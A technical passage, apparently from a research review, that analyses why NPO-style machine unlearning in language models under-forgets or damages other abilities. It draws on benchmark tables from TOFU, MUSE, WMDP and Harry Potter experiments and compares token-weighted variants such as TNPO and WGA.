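Some of the forgetting also largely disappeared when the prompt changed. When Yang and colleagues asked the Harry Potter questions inside a role-play prompt that discouraged vague answers, NPO with the KL term scored 39.69, against 40.58 for the initial model. Results also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, NPO halved the Harry Potter score, from 46.27 to 22.88, and lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, but on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo, NPO with a KL term produced no forgetting.

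### How tight was the anchor in these runs?

Yang and colleagues set β to 0.05, which looks loose, since the log-ratio has to fall to about −106 before the gradient weight W reaches 0.01. But the log-ratio adds up over every token of the training text, and these texts are long. They cut the biomedical papers to 512 tokens and split the books into pieces of 2,048. Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens gives the rise in perplexity at which the updates fade:

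| Training text | Tokens | Perplexity at W = 0.5 | Perplexity at W = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 512 | 4% higher | 23% higher |
| Harry Potter books | 2,048 | 1% higher | 5% higher |
| Harry Potter question-answer pairs | about 30 | 2.1 times as high | 34 times as high |

A model whose perplexity on a passage has risen by 5% still retains most of the passage's content. This is a strong reason to suspect that the anchor kept the model too close to its starting point in the biology run.

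The calculation does not fully explain the results. By this calculation, the anchor is tighter on the Harry Potter books than on biology, yet the model forgot far more about the books. It also lost 5.7 points on MMLU, a large drop for a 5% rise in perplexity. Early updates may have overshot before the weight faded. The two tasks also used different models, and on WMDP Yang and colleagues trained only selected layers.

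Their measurements of single tokens suggest another way the weight can fade early. In sample answers about Harry Potter, they compared the probabilities of fourteen tokens tied to the books before and after NPO. Seven of the probabilities changed by less than 5%, including those for "Harry", "Ron" and "Snape", while those for "Voldemort" and "Rufus" fell by at least 99%. If something similar happened in the training passages, a few collapsed tokens could have shrunk the weight for everything around them. Training would then have changed the wrong tokens, but on any score that averages over facts, it would look as if it had stopped too early.

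### Passages gone, facts still there

Fan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on MUSE News with NPO and a retain loss. The model no longer reproduced the passages verbatim (VerbMem) but kept most of the facts in them (KnowMem).

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
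| NPO + retain loss | 2.53 | 56.93 | 108.91 | 37.58 |
| GA + retain loss | 4.85 | 31.29 | 108.12 | 28.21 |

NPO lowered the model's score on the forget-set questions by only 6 points, while the retrained model scored 30 points below the initial model. But the NPO model was much worse than the retrained model at continuing the forget-set passages, some of which the retrained model can still continue by guessing. NPO also lowered the score on the retain-set questions by 17 points, nearly three times the drop on the forget-set questions.

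These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. To continue a passage, the model must reproduce the article's wording for many tokens in a row, and one different word can change the rest of the continuation. Answering a question requires only the fact, in any wording, and the question never appeared in the passages. Training on passages lowers the probability of a particular sequence of words, so the model may still produce the fact when prompted another way.

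A second set of runs suggests that suppressing the passages further does little to stop a model from answering questions about them. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for Llama-2-7B trained on MUSE News with NPO and a retain loss. This model under-forgot the passages, staying much closer to where it started, with a VerbMem of 33.7 and a PrivLeak of −86.0. Its forget-set KnowMem was 54.3, almost the same as in the other run, where the model over-forgot the passages, so both models still knew the facts.

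GA with a retain loss, which has no anchor, lowered the forget-set score to 31.29, close to the retrained model's. But it scored nine points lower than NPO on the retain-set questions, so it may have damaged the model's general ability to answer questions about news. A fair comparison would need GA and NPO runs with the same retain-set score.

### Runs that move too far

Zare Zade and colleagues also tested NPO on knowledge about real people, where it moved the model far from its starting point. They chose people well represented in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge and used the model's own answers to questions about them as the forget set. They measured utility on questions about comparable people, called neighbours, with a score that combines six measures, including word overlap with the right answer and the probability the model assigns to it.

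| Method | Forget efficacy | Utility on neighbours | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 36.83 | 61.38 | 63.84 |
| GA + retain loss | 65.73 | 21.76 | 58.80 |
| GA + retain KL | 0.00 | 43.72 | 58.39 |
| NPO + retain loss | 71.44 | 21.38 | 53.49 |
| NPO + retain KL | 72.11 | 27.32 | 51.80 |

Both NPO runs forgot a good deal, and their utility fell by more than half. (GA with a KL term scores zero on forgetting because its output had no variety, which the score counts as failure.) The utility score is a harmonic mean, like TOFU's, so one bad component could explain the fall, but the components confirm the damage. With NPO and a retain loss, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 80.67 to 42.28 for the people to be forgotten, and from 78.21 to 50.41 for their neighbours, whom the model should have remembered.

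*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports similar results for the 10% TOFU task. NPO cut model utility from 0.62 to 0.23 on Llama 3, from 0.59 to 0.19 on Mixtral and from 0.55 to 0.12 on Aya 23. Forget quality reached only 0.03 to 0.06, below the paper's threshold of 0.1. This score doesn't show whether the models forgot too little or too much, but they had clearly not stayed close to their initial state.

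The settings do not line up in any simple way with the outcomes:

| Task and training text | Model | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Outcome for NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 512-token passages | Zephyr-7B | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | Almost no forgetting, little damage |
| Harry Potter, 2,048-token passages | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Some forgetting, some damage |
| MUSE News, articles | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | Some forgetting, little damage |
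| Real people, answers to questions | Llama-3-8B | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 or 5 | Much forgetting, heavy damage |

The last two rows come from Zare Zade and colleagues, who searched the listed ranges for the run on real people. The heaviest damage occurred at the larger β, even though a larger β should keep a model closer to the reference model. Text length probably matters more than β, because answers to questions are much shorter than passages.

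It is also unclear how the NPO loss was computed for those two rows. Zare Zade and colleagues write it with an answer's log-probability averaged over its tokens. At β = 0.1, W would then fall to 0.01 only after the tokens' log-probabilities had dropped by an average of 53, so the anchor would have hardly any effect in practice. NPO would behave much like GA, as it did on real people with a retain loss. But on the 5% TOFU task, NPO had a utility of 57 and GA had 29, which suggests that the runs used the usual summed log-probability instead of the average in the written formula.

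### Larger forget sets

The evidence suggests that larger forget sets mainly cause more damage to the model. If the anchor stopped forgetting too early, one might expect them to leave more knowledge behind instead. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues argue in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that preference-based methods lose more utility as the forget set grows. Their main illustration, however, covers only one size, the 5% TOFU task, where NPO's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten epochs of six steps each.

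They blame NPO for treating every word of an answer as something to forget. To test this, they had ChatGPT-4 mark the words that carried the unwanted facts and applied NPO to those words alone. Utility still fell by 74%. They then added a loss that protected the remaining words, and the decline slowed, but the KL divergence from the initial model remained high on both the forget set and the retain set. KL divergence directly measures distance from the initial model, so the anchored model had moved far from its start even with a loss designed to limit the damage.

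Zare Zade and colleagues tested all three TOFU sizes with NPO and a retain loss, for five epochs each:

| Share of authors to forget | Forget efficacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 3 | 76 |
| 1% | 71.14 | 64.10 |
| 5% | 73.31 | 56.62 |
| 10% | 73.04 | 56.58 |

Forgetting was about equally strong at every forget-set size. Utility dropped from the 1% task to the 5% task and then held steady. On Llama-3.1-8B with a retain KL term, it was higher at 10% (65.50) than at 5% (59.99), so a larger forget set does not always lower utility further. The number of epochs and the batch size were also fixed, so the 10% task got ten times as many updates as the 1% task, and the extra updates alone could explain the additional loss of utility.

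The same team also sent the model a series of forget requests, each for a new group of authors. When each request covered 5% or 10% of the authors, NPO's average of forgetting and utility started out moderately good, then fell sharply as requests accumulated. By the end of the series, the 10% requests had covered 90% of the authors, leaving little retain data to protect the model.

### Curvature around the initial weights

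A model can also stay put because of the shape of the loss around its starting weights. The stability condition in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* gives the point at which steps down the retain loss and up the forget loss carry the weights out of the valley around the initial model. Escape is certain if

$$\Lambda\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\kappa}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha\,n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\right)}.$$

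Λ is the largest curvature of a weighted average of the retain and forget losses. κ, the coherence, measures how much the losses of individual examples curve in the same directions. η is the learning rate, α is the weight on forgetting, B is the batch size, and n_f and n_r are the sizes of the forget and retain sets. When coherence is high, the steps that raise the forget loss and the steps that lower the retain loss largely cancel, so the weights stay where they are. The objective contains no reference model, so a model can resist unlearning without an anchor.

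The curvature needed to meet the condition is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Yang and colleagues ran NPO at one sixth of GA's learning rate, so their NPO run needed six times the curvature. Curvature could in principle have held the NPO run in place and let the GA run escape. The condition also becomes easier to meet as the forget set grows, which would fit the greater damage with larger sets.

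However, the setting of this theory is far from that of a language model. The theorem describes infinitely long training and assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the start. The experiments used simulated curvatures, a two-layer network and an image classifier. In the image experiment, a network trained on noisier pictures forgot faster. After 400 steps, its loss on the forget set was 5.5, compared with 1.4 for a network trained on cleaner pictures. The explanation is that noise makes a network memorise details peculiar to each picture, which it can forget without affecting the rest of what it has learned. By that reasoning, isolated facts about invented authors should be easy to forget, but Fan and colleagues found that NPO did worst on the answers the initial model had memorised most strongly. The two results may not conflict, since one concerns memorised noise and the other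 concerns answers with a high probability.

### Probability that moves to another wording

Lowering the probability of one token must raise the probability of others, and the increase is not spread evenly. For a softmax with scores z, the derivative of log p_y with respect to z_j is 1 − p_y for the target token and −p_j for every other. A GA step therefore changes the scores by

$$\delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad (j\neq y).$$

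The most likely alternative gets the largest boost. Suppose a target has probability 0.90, two alternatives have 0.08 and 0.02, and training adjusts the scores directly. When the target has fallen to 0.01, the first alternative has risen to about 0.98 and the second has dropped to about 0.01. Researchers call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. NPO multiplies all these changes by the same weight, so it follows the same path more slowly.

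If the most likely alternative begins a paraphrase of the same answer, the model can stop using the trained wording but retain the fact. Zhou and colleagues use a related property of the softmax to explain NPO's side effects, namely that training can make a token less likely by raising the scores of other tokens without lowering its own. Under this explanation, the log-ratio on the trained wording would be very low while the model still answered correctly, and a looser anchor would only shift more probability to the paraphrase.

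The MUSE News results look like this, but they would look the same if forgetting a passage failed to carry over to questions about it. Forgetting can fail to carry over even without an anchor. Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN, a method that removes task-related directions from the weights, to make Llama 3 forget TOFU authors in English. The model then passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi written in its own script.

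### How much depends on tuning

Yang and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best result, but they also published some of the other runs. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, NPO's accuracy fell from 44.00 to 40.11 after one epoch and 36.89 after three. Forgetting slowed from 3.9 points in the first epoch to 1.6 points per epoch after that, but it did not stop. The slowdown is consistent with either a fading weight or a learning rate that declines over the run.

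A larger set of runs used 132 short question-answer pairs about Harry Potter. At β = 0.1 and ten epochs, Yang and colleagues varied only the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Harry Potter score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 40.59 | 82.37 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 41.59 | 83.20 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 42.58 | 73.77 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 38.93 | 46.45 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.63 | 13.20 |

With the same anchor, NPO ranged from no forgetting to near-total forgetting across learning rates. A single NPO score at one learning rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the anchor is too tight. In the two middle rows, the model had moved away from its starting point, but in the wrong direction. It lost the knowledge it was meant to keep well before it lost the target knowledge.

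### What would identify the anchor as the cause

The most direct evidence would be the gradient weight W, logged for each example during training. If the model still answers the forget questions, a W near zero means the anchor has stopped the updates, while a W near one means something else is the cause. Fan and colleagues logged these weights on the 5% TOFU task and found that most were still around 1 in the first epoch, though with a wide spread. Yang and colleagues report no weights for their biology run, so it is unclear whether the anchor caused their strongest example of under-forgetting.

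Log-ratios add what the weight cannot show, especially when divided by the number of tokens and measured on paraphrases as well as on the training text. The likely causes would then leave different traces:

| Cause of under-forgetting | Gradient weight W | Log-ratio per token on trained text | Probability of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor too tight | Near 0 | Slightly negative | Still high |
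| Too little training, or curvature | Near 1 | Near 0 | Still high |
| Strong retain term | Levels off above 0 | Levels off | Still high |
| Squeezing | Falls towards 0 | Very negative | Higher than before |

These values should be recorded for each example, because an average can hide evidence for the complaint about wrong examples. Fan and colleagues' NPO model had a forget quality of 0.79 overall on the 5% TOFU task, but close to zero on the most strongly memorised answers. A low average weight could likewise mean that unlearning has stopped on many examples or that a few have collapsed.

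The other test is to change β and see whether forgetting improves. Yang and colleagues did this on the question-answer pairs, with five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶:

| β | Harry Potter score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 40.59 | 82.37 |
| 0.05 | 10.56 | 46.20 |
| 0.1 | 14.70 | 44.87 |
| 0.2 | 41.42 | 55.18 |
| 0.5 | 42.08 | 67.33 |
| 1 | 42.58 | 73.45 |
| 2 | 40.60 | 69.54 |

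This is the best evidence so far that the anchor can prevent forgetting. Only β changed, and the forgetting disappeared between 0.1 and 0.2. But retained knowledge was about ten points higher at 0.2, so the models had also moved different distances overall. Lowering β might therefore just have the same effect as training harder.

To settle that, one would train at several learning rates or training lengths for each β and compare runs that end with the same retained knowledge. If the runs with a smaller β forget more, the anchor was limiting forgetting in a way that extra training could not make up for. If they forget equally well, β mainly sets the speed. Two of Yang and colleagues' runs allow such a comparison. Retained knowledge ended at 73.77 with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and at 73.45 with β = 1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both runs scored 42.58 on Harry Potter despite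 the tenfold difference in β, but neither model had forgotten anything.

Any such comparison would also need several random seeds. At β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the five-epoch run scored 14.70 on Harry Potter and the ten-epoch run scored 38.93, with almost the same retained knowledge. This gap is nearly as large as the one between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and neither a fading weight nor a longer run explains why doubling the training would bring the Harry Potter knowledge back.

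## Why does an anchored objective still damage the model's other abilities?

NPO compares the current model with the reference model only on the answers in the forget set. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so making the forget-set answers less likely can damage other knowledge, even though the anchor slows the drop in their probability. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that NPO cut a model's MMLU score from 58.5 to 43.7, nearly as low as GA with a retain loss (42.6). On WMDP, *Leak@$k$* (2025) found that a model trained with NPO frequently produced gibberish.

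Fan and colleagues blame the reference model for the damage. A gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* suggests that another cause is NPO's use of a single weight for a whole answer.

### Reference model bias

Fan and colleagues introduced the term "reference model bias" for two effects, one of which is uneven unlearning across the forget answers. Some answers are easy to unlearn because the initial model already treats them much as a retrained model would, while others are hard because the initial model has memorised them firmly. NPO's loss falls as either kind moves away from the reference, so training may push the easy answers far past the retrained model's behaviour and leave the hard ones short of it.

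The other effect arises at the start of training, when every gradient weight W is 1 and NPO's updates are therefore the same as GA's. Fan and colleagues argue that utility drops before W has fallen enough to prevent it.

One test of the claim about uneven effort used the 5% TOFU task and scored short and long answers separately. The reasoning was that language models tend to produce lower-quality long answers, which may make those answers easier to unlearn. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half.

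In the other test they controlled memorisation directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set and half of the forget set, then ran unlearning on both halves. The initial model had therefore never seen half of what it was supposed to forget. They compared NPO with SimNPO, their variant without a reference model:

| Score | Initial model | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
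| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, memorised half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

NPO failed to unlearn the memorised half and damaged the model's other abilities more than SimNPO did. Its utility was also lower than the 0.57 it had in the standard 5% run, where the initial model had memorised all the answers. This fits the idea that lowering the probability of answers the model never learned is unnecessary and harms other abilities, although the two runs may have differed in other settings.

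### When does a memorised answer get less push?

Fan and colleagues attribute the failure on the memorised half to its high reference probability, which they say makes the weight W smaller. But W depends only on the ratio of the model's current probability to the reference probability, so a memorised answer has a smaller weight than an unmemorised one exactly when its probability has fallen by a larger factor.

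Two answers with the same current probability can have very different weights. For example, a memorised 20-token answer might start with a probability of 0.99 per token, and another answer of the same length with 0.15. These are roughly the averages that the initial and retrained models give TOFU's forget answers. If both have fallen to 0.10 per token, then at β = 0.1 the memorised answer has a weight of 0.02 and the other has 0.62, so updates on the memorised answer have nearly stopped.

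At the start of training, however, both answers have weight W = 1. The memorised answer is still pushed down less, because the GA gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.01 for the memorised answer's tokens and 0.85 for the unmemorised answer's. GA has the same imbalance without any reference model. The unmemorised answer's probability then falls faster, so its W drops first, which partly corrects the imbalance.

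The real problem with the reference model is that W starts at 1 even for an answer that needs no forgetting. In a synthetic experiment that shows this more cleanly, Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences that move among ten states, but left one of the two forget groups out of training. NPO changed the model's predictions on the unseen group faster than SimNPO did, and it did worse on the learned group. The factor 1 − p cannot explain much of this, because it starts at about 0.9 for the unseen group and 0.73 for the learned one.

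This effect can only be small on the standard TOFU task. The initial model has memorised nearly all the forget answers, giving them an average probability of 0.99, so the reference probabilities vary little. The gap between short and long answers probably has another cause.

### Are short answers under-forgotten or over-forgotten?

Forget quality cannot answer this because it doesn't show the direction of a difference. The scores of 0.58 and 0.81 are also closer than they look. Each half has 100 questions, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of that size gives a p-value of about 0.58 when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.11, and about 0.81 when it is 0.09. If each score comes from a single run, the two results differ by only two questions in a hundred. Both scores are far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

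Averages over the whole forget set suggest that NPO over-forgets. It raised the mean truth ratio from 0.49 to 0.69, slightly past the target of 0.66 set by the retrained model. Fan and colleagues also report probabilities for the forget answers, in a column labeled as one minus the probability. For the unlearned models, however, the values only make sense as the probability itself, since GA's gibberish would otherwise count as perfect recall. On this reading, NPO lowered the average probability to 0.06, below the retrained model's 0.15.

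These averages do not show what happened to short answers in particular. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO unlearns long answers faster, which would leave short ones under-forgotten. They simplify the training dynamics by treating the reference probability as 1, and find that the average log-probability per token changes by

$$m(t)=-\frac{1}{\beta L}\log\big(1+2\beta L^2t\big),$$

where L is the answer's length in tokens and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. When βL is small, the time needed to reach a given probability per token is proportional to 1/L, so long answers fall faster.

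But βL is not small on TOFU. With β = 0.1, it is 2 for a 20-token answer and 6 for a 60-token answer. By the same formula, probability per token halves at t = 0.0375 for the short answer and at t = 0.0875 for the long one. The long answer's probability per token falls further at first, but only until it has dropped by about a third. After that, the long answer's weight has shrunk and the short answer's probability per token falls further. On this calculation, a long enough run would over-forget short answers.

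Some evidence supports Fan and colleagues' view. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set to see how easily the knowledge returned. After NPO, it returned more easily when they used the shortest answers than when they used a random selection. This would happen if NPO had left more knowledge of the short answers in place, but short answers may also be easier to relearn. Comparing the truth ratios for each half would help settle the direction of the error.

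*UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes a bias towards longer texts that earlier methods did not account for. Gradient ascent (GA) has this bias even though it uses no reference model, because it sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a longer answer usually contributes a larger gradient. Dividing by length could reduce the bias while keeping the reference model.

A single NPO run can also garble some answers and fail to forget others. In sample answers from Fan and colleagues, the model repeated that an author's name was "not disclosed" and inserted stray German words such as "Hinweis". On two other questions, it still gave the meaning of the answer it should have forgotten.

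### Measuring damage with gradients

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* introduces a more direct way to measure damage, called the gradient effect or G-effect. It is the dot product of two gradients:

$$e^{(t)}=\nabla_\theta R(\mathcal D;\theta^{(t)})^\top\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_u(\mathcal D_u;\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here L_u is the unlearning objective, computed on the forget set D_u, and R measures how badly the model performs on some dataset D, usually by its prediction loss. A small gradient step with learning rate η changes R by about −ηe, where e is the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse on D. Good unlearning has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or above on other data.

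The G-effect explains why the anchor cannot prevent damage by itself. NPO's gradient is GA's gradient with each answer multiplied by W, so

$$e_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[W(x,y)\,e_{\text{GA}}(x,y)\big],$$

where e_GA(x, y) is the G-effect of a GA update on one answer. W is always positive. If pushing down an answer harms retained knowledge, a smaller W reduces the harm and the forgetting by the same factor, and no value of W turns the harm into a benefit. The weight can only improve the trade-off by choosing well between answers.

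The paper measured these effects on Llama-2-7B with the 5% TOFU task, over about 60 steps. GA's effect on the forget set reached −3.5 × 10⁵, and its damage to other data was on a similar scale. Both effects were much smaller for NPO. At β = 1 or 2, NPO's gain in forgetting was larger than its damage to other data, but this advantage shrank with smaller β. For both methods, the effects were strongest in the shallow layers, where the paper locates general knowledge.

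These measurements complicate the claim that NPO does its damage early because W is near 1. GA was least harmful in about its first 20 steps, when its gain in forgetting could exceed its damage. It did the most damage between steps 20 and 40, once many forget tokens had become extremely unlikely. NPO is most like GA when W is near 1, so it resembles GA before the collapse. Fan and colleagues observed that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs, but a weight near 1 does not by itself show that those updates were excessive. They also raised the learning rate gradually during the first epoch, so some weights may have stayed near 1 because the model had barely changed.

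### NPO's choice of examples

To test whether W weights answers well, the paper grouped forget answers by their weights at steps 5, 10 and 15. For each answer, it calculated how much a GA update would contribute to forgetting and how much it would harm performance on other data.

Answers with large weights tended to do little harm, but they also tended to contribute little to forgetting. A likely reason is that W measures how far an answer's probability has already fallen. Answers with small gradients lose probability slowly, so they keep larger weights than answers with large gradients. Because large gradients can produce both more forgetting and more damage, the weight partly reflects how strong an update is rather than how harmful it is.

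Some of the weights were also clearly wrong. Some answers that would have contributed a lot to forgetting while doing almost no harm got small weights. Many answers with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 at β = 1 would have done a lot of harm, as would many with weights between 0.6 and 0.8 at β = 2. These errors were more common in the early steps, which gives some support to Fan and colleagues' concern about early training. But a larger β would not solve this problem, because it comes from the choice of examples.

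The G-effect is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. Its derivation also largely ignores the order of training batches and the curvature of the loss. The paper acknowledges, too, that prediction loss may be a poor measure of what a model knows.

### Weighting tokens instead of answers

Because NPO gives the facts in an answer and the ordinary words around them the same weight, the paper proposes two objectives that weight tokens separately. Both have the form

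$$\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\log p_i\Big],$$

where p_i is the current model's probability for the answer's i-th token, given the tokens before it. Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies NPO's comparison with the reference model to each token, and weighted gradient ascent (WGA) uses only the current model's confidence:

$$w_i^{\text{TNPO}}=\frac{2p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta}+p_{i,\text{ref}}^{\beta}},\qquad w_i^{\text{WGA}}=p_i^{\alpha}.$$

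The setting α decides how quickly WGA's weight falls with confidence. For Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU task, the paper used β = 5 for TNPO and α = 7 for WGA. With these settings, the weights on three example tokens would be:

| Token | Initial probability | Current probability | TNPO weight | WGA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, hardly changed | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Memorised, about half as likely | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
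| Never memorised | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.000002 |

TNPO and WGA both strongly reduce the probability of memorised tokens and nearly stop once it has halved. On tokens that were already unlikely under the initial model, TNPO starts at full strength, while WGA does almost nothing. WGA therefore avoids the wasted effort that Fan and colleagues describe. This difference should matter less on TOFU than elsewhere, because the initial model assigns high probability to most forget tokens.

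Token weights are not necessarily largest on the words that carry the facts. In an answer about an author winning the "illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave small weights to parts of "illustrious" and "Irwin" and a large weight to "his". The paper describes this as counterintuitive and leaves open whether it is a flaw. A small TNPO weight could also mean that the model has already forgotten the token and the method is working as intended. The method in *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead learns which tokens matter and adds these weights to NPO's log-ratio, which keeps the reference model but directs more of the unlearning update at relevant tokens.

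### Results on TOFU

The paper evaluates these methods mainly by extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer's opening a model needs to reproduce the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 6 tokens of a 30-token answer scores 0.8, and one that needs nearly the whole answer scores close to 0. The score should be high on retained data and low on forgotten data. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% task, with a retain KL term:

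| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forgotten | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.635 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| GA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| NPO | 0.130 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| TNPO | 0.453 | 0.019 | 0.638 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| WGA | 0.664 | 0.029 | 0.624 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

NPO's model lost as much of the answers it was meant to retain as of those it was meant to forget, so its unlearning was not selective on this measure. TNPO used the same frozen reference model but forgot more and retained over three times as much. The reference therefore cannot be the only cause of NPO's damage, and part of it comes from weighting each answer as a whole.

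The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of granularity, because β also differed. The paper used β = 0.5 for NPO. If the probability of a 30-token answer falls evenly across its tokens, NPO's weight reaches 0.01 when each token still has 70% of its initial probability, while TNPO's reaches 0.01 only when a token has fallen to 35%. TNPO's anchor was therefore looser for answers of this length, yet TNPO did less damage.

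WGA retained more than TNPO here, but TNPO retained slightly more on the 5% task (0.502 against 0.471). With the smaller Phi-1.5, WGA retained more at every forget-set size. Removing the reference may therefore add to the benefit of weighting tokens, but these results do not show a consistent advantage on Llama.

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with the one behind the G-effect, tests granularity more cleanly. It averages WGA's confidence-based weights over groups of tokens, whole answers or whole batches. Finer weights generally balanced forgetting and retention better. With coarser weights, raising the exponent improved retention but usually made forgetting much weaker. These tests used no reference model, so granularity matters even without one.

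### How much of the damage comes from tuning?

The same team also found much less damage from NPO. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, Yang, Wang and colleagues used a plain retain loss instead of a retain KL term:

| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forgotten | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.635 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| NPO | 0.642 | 0.095 | 0.614 | 0.016 |
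| WGA | 0.647 | 0.003 | 0.630 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

In the later experiment, NPO's extraction strength on retained data was almost the same as WGA's and nearly five times as high as in the earlier one. The main difference was that WGA forgot more, although NPO still retained about 0.09 less than WGA on the 1% and 5% tasks. The retain term or other settings must therefore explain much of the severe damage in the earlier experiment, since NPO's anchor and answer-level weights did not make it unavoidable. This differs from MUSE, where a retain KL term kept NPO's model close to its starting point.

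*OpenUnlearning* (2025) gave each method 27 tuning trials on the 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO kept nearly all of the model's general abilities, with a utility of 0.99 on a scale where the initial model's is 1.00. But it forgot too much, scoring 0.52 for removing memorised knowledge, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. Tuning can evidently prevent most of the utility loss without bringing the model close to the retrained one on the forget set.

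The advantage of token-wise weights may also depend on the task. When Yang, Wang and colleagues tested methods on WMDP without a retain term, NPO lowered the MMLU score only from 0.585 to 0.561, while WGA lowered it to 0.296, not far above guessing. But NPO preserved general knowledge better here largely because it forgot less. It lowered accuracy on the biology questions only from 0.646 to 0.526, while WGA lowered it to 0.247. Removing the reference, as SimNPO does, does not reliably prevent damage either. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO often greatly reduced utility even with a retain loss.

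### Extraction strength and forget quality disagree

The choice of score changes which method looks best. In the first 10% experiment, NPO has slightly higher forget quality than TNPO and much higher forget quality than WGA, but the two newer methods, TNPO and WGA, do better on extraction strength. All three forget qualities are far below 0.05, so none of these models resembles the retrained one. The conflict between the scores is sharper in the later experiment, where WGA reduced extraction strength on forgotten data from 0.861 to 0.003 but its forget quality was still almost as low as the initial model's.

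Extraction strength on the forget set rewards complete removal, while forget quality rewards resemblance to the retrained model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* explicitly aims for complete removal and argues that the two goals usually agree. They do in some of its experiments, such as the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, where TNPO and WGA both had a forget quality of about 0.92, against 0.27 for NPO. On the 5% task, however, NPO's forget quality was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while TNPO's stayed at its pre-unlearning value of 10⁻¹⁴.

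WGA's low extraction strength and low forget quality have two possible explanations. WGA might have over-forgotten, making the answers much less likely than they are under the retrained model, or it might have disrupted the exact wording but left right answers more likely than wrong ones. With α = 7, WGA's updates nearly stop once a token's probability falls to 0.5, and a different token can become the most likely one soon after. This would be enough to prevent word-for-word reproduction but might hardly change the truth ratio, which compares right and wrong answers. The low extraction strength on rephrased answers does not rule out this second explanation, because that measure also requires the exact words.

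Neither score is clearly better. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) argued for extraction strength, and OpenUnlearning tested it against 11 other measures by checking how well each one separated 30 models trained with the target knowledge from 30 trained without it. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the truth ratio scored 0.95 and extraction strength 0.92. Extraction strength was more reliable after researchers compressed the models or retrained them on the forgotten data, with a combined robustness of 0.79 against the truth ratio's 0.59. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the test with 20 measures, and extraction strength scored 0.89 for separation and 0.86 for robustness. These tests evaluated the truth ratio itself, not the p-value that TOFU calculates from it.

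A model's output can also have low word overlap with an answer and still paraphrase it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example where NPO reduced the overlap to 0.29, but the model still discussed the health effects of modern diets, the subject it was supposed to forget. For TNPO and WGA, the average truth ratio would help distinguish the two explanations of their low forget quality. A value above the retrained model's would suggest over-forgetting, and a value below it would suggest that the model still favours the right answers.

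## Is the same limit known from preference tuning in general?

The same limit is known from ordinary preference tuning, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful. In that setting, DPO's updates can shrink while the model still assigns a higher probability to the worse of two answers. Unlearning that trains a model to refuse has a severe form of this problem. NPO has only part of it because it uses no preferred answer.

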